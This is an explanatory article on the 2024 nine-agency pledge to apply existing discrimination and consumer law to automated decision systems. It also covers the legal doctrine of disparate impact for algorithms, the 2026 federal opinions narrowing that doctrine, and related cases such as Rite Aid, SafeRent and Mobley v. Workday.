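# The April 2024 US interagency pledge to enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems

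## What was the pledge, and what did it say?

On April 4, 2024, nine US federal agencies declared that the civil rights, fair housing, employment, credit and consumer laws they already enforce apply to decisions that software makes or helps to make. The five-page declaration, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), expanded a statement that four agencies had issued a year earlier. Without making new law, both versions warned lenders, landlords, employers and other businesses that using software in a decision would not excuse a violation of existing law. Congress had passed no comprehensive statute on AI, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023), read the earlier version as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely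 to pass one soon.

### From four agencies to nine

Four officials issued the 2023 statement on April 25 of that year. Rohit Chopra directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises financial companies and writes and enforces the rules that protect their customers. Kristen Clarke led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces laws against discrimination in housing, lending, education, voting and other fields. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work. Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive or unfair business practices and unfair methods of competition. Khan summarized their position in a press release from the FTC (2023): "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." In its own release, the CFPB encouraged engineers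 and data scientists to report discrimination they knew of in their companies' algorithms.

Six months later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI policy. It directed the Attorney General to have the head of the Civil Rights Division convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days to discuss how to use their powers against discrimination by automated systems (Federal Register, 2023). The order could only "encourage" independent regulatory agencies, including the CFPB and the FTC, because presidents traditionally did not command such agencies directly.

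The officials first met on January 10, 2024. Clarke opened by presenting the 2023 statement as part of the Civil Rights Division's approach, according to the Justice Department. Officials from fourteen other agencies joined the Justice Department at the second meeting, on April 3, and the enlarged pledge followed the next day. It added the Departments of Education, Health and Human Services (HHS), Homeland Security (DHS), Housing and Urban Development (HUD), and Labor. The Justice Department also listed Agriculture, Commerce, Interior, Transportation, Treasury and the Social Security Administration at the April 3 meeting, but they did not sign. The Civil Rights Division had held a fourth meeting by the first anniversary of Biden's order, according to a later Justice Department release, but by the end of January 2025 a new order in the Federal Register (2025) referred to Biden's as revoked.

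Ten officials signed for the nine agencies, because the Justice Department signed twice. Clarke signed again for the Civil Rights Division. Brian Boynton signed for the Civil Division, whose Consumer Protection Branch had joined and was working on AI-enabled scams. The department's press release spoke of five "cabinet-level" agencies joining, yet no cabinet secretary's name is on the document. The heads of civil rights offices signed for Education, HHS and DHS, a fair housing official signed for HUD, and the department's top lawyer signed for Labor. These were the people who ran enforcement, and they could commit their own offices more readily than their departments. (Readers may also meet the date April 3, which the EEOC put on its web copy.)

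### What the text said

The signers defined "automated systems" as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate workflows and help people complete tasks or make decisions. This definition covers both neural networks and simple formulas that rank rental applicants, so the agencies did not need to argue about what counts as AI. In *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed the broad definition, saying that it replaced a marketing term. WilmerHale called the definition "expansive" and told clients that it covered many algorithms businesses already used.

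The pledge then named three places where discrimination can enter a system. It gave no worked examples, but the signers' other remarks supply some.

**Data.** A dataset may leave out some groups, contain errors or reflect past bias. It may also include information that correlates with a protected trait, as postal codes can with race. In *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, Chopra said that developers build home-valuation algorithms from records that may reinforce old biases. Chopra also cited an analysis of two million mortgage applications, which found that algorithms were 80 percent more likely to deny Black families than white families with similar finances. That figure shows a gap but does not establish its cause. Mortgage companies replied that the researchers had not seen all the data the algorithms used.

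**Opacity.** Chopra thought that reply only illustrated the next problem. Many systems are "black boxes" whose workings are unclear to most people and sometimes even to their developers, which makes it hard to tell whether the systems are fair. Chopra said some lenders used credit models so complex that the lenders could not explain the results, although the law requires them to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

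**Design and use.** A developer may misjudge who will use a system, in what setting they will use it, or what the procedure it replaces was for. For example, a timed test that assumes every job applicant types at a normal speed will give lower scores to applicants whose disability slows their hands, even for jobs that involve little typing. Customers can also cause problems, and HUD's part of the pledge warned landlords against using screening companies whose algorithms make the decision for them.

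The pledge's central legal claim is that existing authorities apply to automated systems and new technologies "just as they apply to other practices." Each agency contributed a supporting entry on its powers and its work so far.

| Agency | Law it brought | What it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Consumer finance laws, including the duty to explain credit denials | Two circulars on opaque credit models; a proposed rule on home valuation models |
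| Justice Department | Constitutional provisions, civil rights statutes such as the Fair Housing Act, and consumer protection law | A court brief on tenant screening; work on AI-enabled scams |
| EEOC | Employment discrimination laws, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act | Two technical assistance documents for employers |
| FTC | The FTC Act and other consumer and competition laws | A ban on one company's use of facial recognition; orders to destroy algorithms |
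| Education | Civil rights laws that bind federally funded schools and programs | Its power to investigate complaints about educational technology |
| HHS | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health care | A coming rule on that section; a transparency rule for health records software; 2022 guidance on medical devices |
| DHS | Civil rights law as it binds activities that DHS runs or assists | An internal policy on the department's own use of AI |
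| HUD | The Fair Housing Act | Guidance warning landlords about screening algorithms |
| Labor | Antidiscrimination duties of federal contractors and of public workforce programs | A published answer on AI hiring tools; new document demands in contractor reviews |

The agencies' entries are uneven. Education cited no case and no guidance on automated systems. DHS wrote almost entirely about limits on its own conduct rather than enforcement against others. The most concrete entries came from agencies that had already acted. For example, the Justice Department and HUD had filed a court brief in a Massachusetts lawsuit by renters who alleged that a scoring system discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. The brief explained how the Fair Housing Act applies to such systems.

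The pledge closed with a promise to monitor automated systems, promote responsible innovation, and "vigorously use our collective authorities" to protect people's rights, whether violations occurred through traditional means or advanced technology.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The 2024 pledge repeats the definition, the three sources of discrimination, the sentence on existing authorities and the final promise from the 2023 *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues. The title, the order and the agencies' entries changed.

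The 2024 title replaced "Discrimination and Bias," the wrong named in the 2023 title, with four bodies of law: civil rights, fair competition, consumer protection and equal opportunity. This change may mean little, because a copy of the 2023 text by Chopra and colleagues on the EEOC's website also has the longer title. The EEOC either used that wording from the start or relabeled the page later. The agencies also reversed the order of the text in 2024, describing how software can discriminate before setting out their powers.

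In the 2023 statement, the EEOC's entry cited only the commission's explanation of how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. A month later, the commission published another on how such software may lead to disparate impact under Title VII (when a neutral practice falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification), and the 2024 text cites both. Labor's entry also covered disparate impact. Its contractor office said it would treat AI selection tools with an adverse impact as it treats any other selection method. The Department of Labor (2024) explained that the office had also begun to require paperwork on the AI that contractors use to recruit, screen and hire.

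In its 2023 entry, the FTC warned that companies may violate the FTC Act by using automated tools "that have discriminatory impacts," making unsubstantiated claims about AI, or deploying AI before taking steps to assess and reduce its risks. It also cited an FTC report on the danger of AI tools that are biased "by design." The 2024 entry replaced all of this with an enforcement example, the facial recognition ban that the FTC had imposed on the drugstore chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Both entries mentioned that the FTC had made firms destroy algorithms trained on improperly collected data, though one of the two linked cases changed from Weight Watchers to Amazon's Alexa.

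The signers gave no reason for the cut. It may have been simple editing, since a completed case is a better example than a blog post's warning. As a result of the cut, the most direct statement in 2024 that discriminatory results alone could break the law came from the EEOC and Labor, under laws written about discrimination, rather than from the FTC, under a general consumer statute, as it had in 2023.

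Other entries grew longer. The CFPB now cited two circulars instead of one. The original rejected complexity as a defense, and the newer one addressed the need for lenders to give accurate and specific reasons when they refuse credit. The CFPB also said it was considering a rule on data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal information. The Justice Department, which had discussed only civil rights in 2023, now also discussed crimes that involve generative AI.

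### The closing note

Both versions end with the same note in small print, which says the document is for information only and gives no technical assistance on complying with federal law. It is not "final agency action," has no immediate and direct legal effect, creates no new rights or obligations, and "is not enforceable."

In administrative law, a "final agency action" is one that completes an agency's decision and has legal consequences. In general, people can challenge an agency's decision in court only once it is final. The agencies stated that the pledge was not a final agency action, which made it hard to challenge, so a software vendor that disliked the text had nothing to ask a judge to strike down. The disclaimer also left the pledge with no legal force of its own. A rejected tenant could sue a landlord under the Fair Housing Act but could not sue anyone for breaking the pledge,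 and no one could compel an agency to bring the cases it had promised. An agency could also abandon the pledge without repealing a rule.

The signers nevertheless treated the pledge as a commitment. HUD later presented its guidance on the targeting of online housing advertisements as following from its April 4 pledge.

### Reception

Most of the recorded argument about the pledge concerns the 2023 version. The sharpest critic was Brad Newman, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie who specializes in AI, who told VentureBeat that the statement was "a nothing burger" with "nothing actionable" in it. Newman also called it anti-innovation, because it condemned bias without explaining which uses of AI were lawful and which were not. The same article carried praise from Jesse Lehrich of the advocacy group Accountable Tech, who liked that it made clear AI had no exemption from discrimination law,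 and from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser to the Biden administration, who called it "a strong statement." (The article also credited the agencies with promises to make systems explainable and auditable. The published text contains none.)

Lawyers who advised companies took a middle view. WilmerHale wrote that the statement "does not break any new ground," but still told clients to inventory their automated systems and document how they tested them. A lawyer quoted by HR Dive called it a commitment to enforce existing laws with closer scrutiny of AI. McDermott (2023) thought the agencies' serious language and earlier enforcement made the statement "no simple theater."

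Newman was right about the text. It contains no test for bias, no threshold and no list of forbidden practices, and its closing note disclaims any advice on compliance. The specific guidance that existed was in the documents it linked to, mainly the CFPB's circulars and the EEOC's technical assistance. A company that read only the joint statement would have learned that the agencies were watching, but little about what to change.

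Civil rights groups supported the agencies but wanted them to do more. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Supports Federal Government's Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination* (2023), the group's technology officer, Michael Akinwumi, asked companies and agencies to also recognize the value of monitoring systems after deployment. Ten organizations went further in February 2024, in Upturn's *Letter to DOJ re* (2024). They thanked the Justice Department for its work, wrote that "more guidance is necessary," and asked for an interagency policy statement of the principles agencies would use to decide whether an algorithm discriminates unlawfully. They also wanted the agencies to pursue ways to require companies to test their systems and regularly search for less discriminatory alternatives.

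The enlarged pledge appeared two months after that letter and drew mostly plain news reports. Bloomberg Law's *AI Discrimination Will Be Enforcement Target, Agencies Say* (2024) described the nine agencies as "doubling down," while Government Executive's *5 agencies join Justice in pledge to protect civil rights* and the human resources association SHRM summarized the text without judging it. None of the three mentioned the missing FTC warning. On the ten organizations' request, the April text still did not say how an agency would decide that an algorithm had broken the law, though it had more signatures and citations than its predecessor.

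## How do older laws apply to a decision made by software?

A person disadvantaged by an automated system, or an agency acting for that person, can use the laws behind the pledge in four main ways.

The most familiar claim is disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans it at work, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans it in housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans it in lending. A disparate impact claim challenges a neutral practice that has unjustified unequal effects, and it needs no proof of intent. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act allow such claims, but lawyers disagree about whether ECOA does. ECOA also requires a lender to send each applicant it refuses an adverse action notice giving the specific reasons. Section 5 of the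 FTC Act bans unfair practices that cause consumers substantial injury, and from 2022 to 2024 the FTC used that ban against discrimination.

### When nobody intended it

Intent is easy to find in some software. An employer who sets a hiring tool to reject women has broken Title VII as surely as one who tells a manager to do it. Using a stand-in for the forbidden trait does not help. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), accepted that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral trait because it expects the trait to track a protected one, as gray hair tracks age. (The office is the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to federal agencies, and it takes a narrow view of discrimination claims.)

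A model can arrive at such stand-ins without anyone choosing them. Suppose developers train a hiring model on a company's personnel records to give high scores to applicants who resemble promoted employees. If earlier managers mostly promoted men, the model may give lower scores for details that are more common in women's applications, such as a break in employment. The developers may never have looked at sex, and may not know which details the model relies on. A claimant could not then prove intent to discriminate, because nobody had it. Disparate impact doesn't require proof of intent, so it matters more than the other routes when software makes the decision.

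The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required some workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), neither requirement had a significant relationship to job performance, and both fell harder on Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the justices still ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation." The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), the document on hiring software that the pledge cited, builds on the same body of law.

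### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a trucking company uses software to screen applicants for dispatcher jobs. One hundred men and one hundred women apply, and the tool passes 60 men and 40 women. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Under 1978 federal guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 48 women to reach that ratio.

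The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that does not appear in Title VII. It also ignores the number of applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool passes six men and four women, the ratio is again 0.67, but luck could easily account for a difference of two people. With a hundred of each, luck would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. The FTC's August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* listed the rule among "suspect" statistical methods. The EEOC has sent a plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

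The women must identify the particular practice that caused the gap, because a low ratio alone does not win the case. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected the argument of salmon cannery workers who had shown only that the cannery jobs were mostly nonwhite and the other jobs mostly white. If the women's expert finds that the software deducts points for any break in employment longer than six months, and that more of the women had taken such breaks, they can challenge that deduction. If they show that the elements of the software's decision process cannot be separated for analysis, Title VII lets them challenge the process as a whole.

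The company must then prove that the deduction is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." It might check whether, among the dispatchers it has hired, those with long breaks made more mistakes or quit sooner. If they did no worse, the company will struggle to justify the deduction. The 1978 guidelines call this kind of check a validation study and set detailed standards for it.

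Even if the study supports the company, the women can still win. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), they must show that the company refuses to adopt an available alternative that has "less disparate impact" and serves its legitimate needs. Their expert rebuilds the tool without the deduction and runs the same 200 applications through it. The new version passes 55 men and 50 women, a ratio of 0.91, and predicts performance just as well. If the company keeps the old version, it is liable. This step is easier with software than with paper tests because an expert can change one feature and count who passes.

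### A loan refused without a reason

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a car loan based on a model that weighs several hundred details about each applicant. The loan officer sees only her score of 580 and the cutoff of 620. ECOA entitles the applicant to specific reasons, and under Regulation B, which implements it, telling her that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. If the bank cannot work out what lowered her score, it cannot write a lawful notice. In the circulars that the pledge cited, the CFPB rejected a model's complexity as an excuse.

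She does not have to show that the bank treated her worse than anyone else, because the missing explanation is itself a violation. The bank could switch to a simpler model or use a program that estimates how much each detail contributed, but a wrong estimate would make the notice wrong too. A bank that truthfully cites her short time in her job has complied with the notice requirement, even if that criterion disadvantages women. But she then knows what to correct or challenge, and she has a right to the explanation whether or not ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

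### Four statutes of unequal strength

The statutes differ in how well their wording supports liability for unintended effects.

| Statute | Words at issue | Standing of disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | "otherwise adversely affect"; since 1991, also "disparate impact" | Supreme Court accepted it in 1971; Congress wrote it into the text in 1991 |
| Fair Housing Act | "otherwise make unavailable" | Supreme Court accepted it in 2015 |
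| ECOA | "discriminate against any applicant" | Supreme Court has never decided |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | "unfair … acts or practices" | No court has ruled on the FTC's theory; one court rejected the CFPB's version |

The 2015 housing decision, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, supplied the test for whether other statutes allow impact claims. The justices asked whether a law's text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and whether allowing impact claims fits the law's purpose. They found that the Fair Housing Act meets this test. It forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of a protected trait, and when Congress amended it in 1988, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question had accepted impact claims. The Court also held that a statistical gap alone cannot create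 liability, that the claimant must trace the gap to a policy, and that the defendant must be allowed to explain the policy's purpose.

ECOA has no comparable phrase about effects, so supporters of disparate impact claims have relied on its legislative history. When Congress added race and other traits to the statute in 1976, committees in both chambers wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve followed that view in a 1977 regulation. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney noted in *Are Disparate Impact Claims Legally Cognizable Under ECOA?* that the Supreme Court has not settled the question. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, no appeals court has squarely accepted such claims. In *Stemming the Rising Risk of Credit Inequality*, Procaccini (2015) saw the litigation over the Fair Housing Act as part of a campaign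 to eliminate disparate impact altogether.

On June 12, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the FTC that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. It reasoned that a lender who discriminates "because of" a trait must have that trait in mind, and that committee reports from 1976 cannot change the meaning of words Congress enacted in 1974. In 2018, the same office had informally advised the CFPB that the opposite reading was reasonable. The office explained that courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so it now looked for the single best reading.

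*Inclusive Communities* poses a problem for the office because the Court also allowed impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other real estate transactions and is worded much like ECOA. The office answered that the justices had carried the effects language over from the neighboring section, and that ECOA contains no such language to carry over. This is plausible, but a court could reasonably disagree.

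The theory that discrimination can be an unfair practice was newer and weaker. Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, argued in 2020 that the agency should use it against discriminatory algorithms. Under Section 5, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In October 2022 a majority of commissioners first applied that test to discrimination, in a settlement with the car dealer Passport Automotive, which they accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. A majority applied it again in an August 2024 settlement with another dealer, Coulter Motor Company.

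Two commissioners dissented from the theory each time. In the Passport case, Noah Phillips objected that the unfairness count added no conduct or remedy to what the other counts already covered. In the Coulter case, Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman, mocked the idea that Congress had passed the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history in 1938 and nobody had noticed until 2022. The day after Coulter, the commission filed a complaint on nearly identical facts against Asbury Automotive, a dealer that refused to settle, but left out the unfairness count. Ferguson inferred that the majority did not want a court to examine it.

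The CFPB had also claimed that its power over unfair practices, which Congress modeled on Section 5, covered discrimination. A federal district court in Texas rejected that claim in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023). The court reasoned that Congress would have used clear language to grant so much power and would have named the protected groups and the available defenses. It added that Congress had given the CFPB authority over discrimination only in specific fields such as credit. The FTC cited this ruling in August 2026 when it renounced its own theory, though in the same statement it discounted district court rulings that favor impact claims under ECOA because such rulings bind only the parties. Still, Section 5 doesn't list protected groups, and the theory's supporters would have had to overcome that in any court.

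### The constitutional case against disparate impact

These textual objections do not work against Title VII, which names disparate impact. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel therefore relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers to do so. Yet nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. Gail Heriot, a law professor whom the FTC quoted, has offered $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who can identify a real job requirement that does not, and she has not yet paid. An employer who fears a lawsuit will therefore monitor the racial results of its hiring and adjust them. In the office's view, a law that pushes employers toward racial balancing in this way compels discrimination, which it was supposed to prevent.

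The office's main example was *Ricci*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that doing so was intentional discrimination under Title VII, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit. The majority left the constitutional question open, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to answer it. The office also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

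The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are void and that Title VII's disparate impact provision is constitutional only as a way to detect probable intent. In its view, this required three corrections. First, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless proven otherwise. Second, a claimant must prove that the practice itself caused the gap. Third, the claimant must prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost, and loses if that is reasonably debatable.

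On this reading, the trucking company would probably win at the second step without a validation study, because a long break from work could plausibly affect performance. The office objected to such studies in particular. It counted between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the 1978 guidelines, depending on the type of study.

The FTC also complained about the available evidence. Lenders and sellers often have no data on their customers' race, so agencies estimate it from surnames and addresses. An agency may then have to infer that a disparity exists before it can infer the cause.

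### The replies

Defenders of disparate-impact liability begin with the text Congress added to Title VII in 1991. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, pointed out in *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026) that a statistical gap alone has never been enough to prove a violation. The claimant must tie the gap to a practice, and the employer can justify that practice. An employer with a sound test therefore has a defense that does not involve hiring by race. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the guidelines make this defense so expensive that employers turn to racial balancing instead. Its opinion supports this claim mostly with judges' predictions and legal scholarship rather than data on hiring.

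The defenders have a stronger case about what "business necessity" means. *Wards Cove* had required workers to prove that a practice lacked justification, and in 1991 Congress moved that burden to the employer. Congress also directed courts to judge alternative practices by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. The office still quoted *Wards Cove* to support its requirement that an alternative be equally effective, although it could also cite an opinion that four justices joined in 1988. The office's lenient standard for employers comes largely from *Inclusive Communities*, a housing case in which the justices discussed the danger of racial quotas at length but still allowed disparate impact claims.

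The Justice Department's past position also conflicts with the views of Scalia and the department's present lawyers. The department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed under President Clinton, opposed a Philadelphia transit authority's request for Supreme Court review of a disparate impact case over a hiring cutoff score.

The last reply is about proof. Chopra argued in 2020 that direct evidence of discriminatory intent is hard to find and that machine learning made impact analysis more important. The FTC later answered, quoting Justice Samuel Alito, that judges have "decades of experience sniffing out pretext." But pretext is a false reason given to hide a real one, and an owner who never noticed the pattern a model learned may be telling the truth. The Office of Legal Counsel's rule on stand-ins covers only lenders who chose one deliberately, so it doesn't reach those whose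 models found one on their own.

The Office of Legal Counsel's Title VII opinion is slightly more favorable to claimants. There, the office accepted that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial effect can support an inference of intent. A claimant who could rebuild a hiring model to narrow its racial effect without losing accuracy might meet even that standard. However, the office also wrote that neutral actions count as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. A developer who compares two equally accurate models and picks the one with the smaller racial gap could then be accused of intentional discrimination. *Ricci* offers some protection, because the majority said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Courts have not yet decided how that applies to a model that a company keeps retraining.

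### Whom the opinions bind

The June opinions guide federal agencies and do not bind courts. The law firm Epstein Becker Green wrote in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the Title VII opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. The National Women's Law Center said the opinion applies to the executive agencies that enforce the relevant statutes. It cited a March 2026 ruling in which a California federal court rejected the office's reading of a law on the CFPB's funding. Private and state-law claims also survive, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The FTC's statement has even less formal force, since its first footnote disclaims any binding effect on the public or the commission.

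A rejected job applicant can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII, and a rejected tenant can bring one under the Fair Housing Act, which neither opinion reinterpreted. A refused borrower can still ask a judge to adopt the earlier reading of ECOA. But private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, so once the FTC gave up the unfairness theory, nobody else could take it to court.

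## What did the agencies do about it before January 2025?

The agencies had done most of their best-known work on automated systems before they signed the pledge. In the nine and a half months between the pledge and the change of administration, they published rules and guidance and filed one notable court brief. None of the nine agencies appears to have filed a discrimination suit over an automated system in that time.

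### Three cases from before the pledge

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and so turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them reapplied with a later birth date on an otherwise identical application and got an interview offer, as AI Law Wiki's *ITutorGroup EEOC Settlement* recounts. The EEOC sued in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000. It had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but it also accepted at least five years of monitoring.

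Claims Journal (2023) described this as the EEOC's first suit over the use of AI in employment decisions. That description overstates the role of AI, because the alleged rule only compared a birth date with a cutoff, which a clerk could have done by hand. The EEOC alleged plain disparate treatment, so the case gave employers little idea of how the agency would handle a model that had learned a pattern nobody chose.

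The drugstore chain Rite Aid used a more sophisticated system, facial recognition, to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. Its watch list held tens of thousands of images, many of them low-quality ones from security cameras and employees' phones. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the system produced thousands of false matches, including some with people added to the list over incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian communities than in plurality-white ones.

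The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairness under Section 5 and with violating a 2010 data security order. Unlike in the Passport case, the unfairness claim was about missing safeguards. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not asked its vendors whether they had tested the technology's accuracy, had not tested it itself, and had not tracked false matches. The FTC treated the higher risk to some racial groups as one of the dangers the company had failed to consider, so it did not have to argue that discrimination is itself an unfair practice. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Zboraj reported in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement* that the company disagreed with the allegations. Because the case settled, no court tested them.

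The government was not a party to the SafeRent case. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women who pay part of their rent with federal housing vouchers, sued in May 2022, saying they had lost apartments because of their "SafeRent Score." The score drew on credit history, debts unrelated to renting, and evictions. It did not account for vouchers, which make it more likely that the landlord will get the rent. The plaintiffs alleged that the formula put Black and Hispanic renters at a disadvantage because they tend to have lower credit scores and are more likely to use vouchers.

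The Justice Department and HUD filed their brief in January 2023, three months before the 2023 statement. The *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023) took no position on the facts but disputed the defendants' reading of the law. SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act does not cover screening companies. The departments replied that it does, based on the statute's wording and earlier rulings. The defendants also wanted the plaintiffs to show at the outset that the score was "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary," and to supply statistics on the whole formula. The departments answered that this would move the last stage of a disparate impact case to the beginning, before the company had said what purpose its score served. The timing matters a great deal with software, because an outsider usually cannot study a formula until a court makes its owner hand over records.

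The judge let those claims against SafeRent proceed, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reported that for five years SafeRent must require landlords who request a score to certify that the applicant does not use a housing voucher. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of liability. The settlement cannot be attributed to the Fair Housing Act alone, because the plaintiffs had also sued under Massachusetts law and one of the two groups in the settlement included voucher holders of any race.

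### The Workday brief

On April 9, 2024, five days after the pledge, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley in his lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organizations. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, and says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

That choice created a legal problem, because federal employment discrimination laws mainly cover employers, unions and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin had dismissed Mobley's first complaint but allowed him to revise it. In its brief, the EEOC (2024) argued that the law might cover Workday as an employment agency because it screens and refers applicants, as an indirect employer because it controls access to jobs, or as an agent because employers have handed it part of their hiring. The EEOC took no position on whether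 the software discriminated. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency* described the filing as apparently the agency's first friend-of-the-court brief on AI bias.

On July 12, 2024, Lin rejected the employment agency theory, which took up about six pages of the EEOC's brief, and accepted the agent theory, which took up about two. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, called the theories of vendor liability "novel." According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving Mobley with disparate impact claims.

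The case has continued without the EEOC's help. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On March 6, 2026, she ruled that job applicants, not only employees, may bring disparate impact claims under the ADEA. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up this order as "not much, carry on," though some coverage treated it as a landmark. In June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, warned that California companies could therefore face such claims from applicants in other states. In her latest reported ruling, in July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age decision early,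 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Workday says that the claims are false and that its customers make the hiring decisions. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse class status for the race, sex, age and disability claims (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because rejected applicants will describe rejection whichever employer they applied to, and a disparate impact claim depends on how pass rates differ between groups. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

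### Other AI cases after the pledge

The signers brought AI cases in 2024, but on grounds other than discrimination. In August the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its rent-setting software helped landlords avoid competing with one another. In September the FTC announced five cases against companies that it said had used AI to deceive people or had made deceptive claims about it. The case closest to discrimination came in December, when the FTC accused the facial recognition company IntelliVision of falsely claiming that its software had no gender or racial bias. Because the alleged offense was making an unsupported claim, the FTC did not have to show that the software had harmed anyone because of race or sex.

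The EEOC had taken no major enforcement action over bias in AI hiring tools before the administration changed, according to TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*.

### Rules and guidance

The agencies produced much more on paper than in court.

| Date | Document | Main content | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29, 2024 | Labor guidance for federal contractors | Contractors stay responsible when they use a vendor's AI, and must validate tools that have an adverse impact | The 2023 executive order set a one-year deadline |
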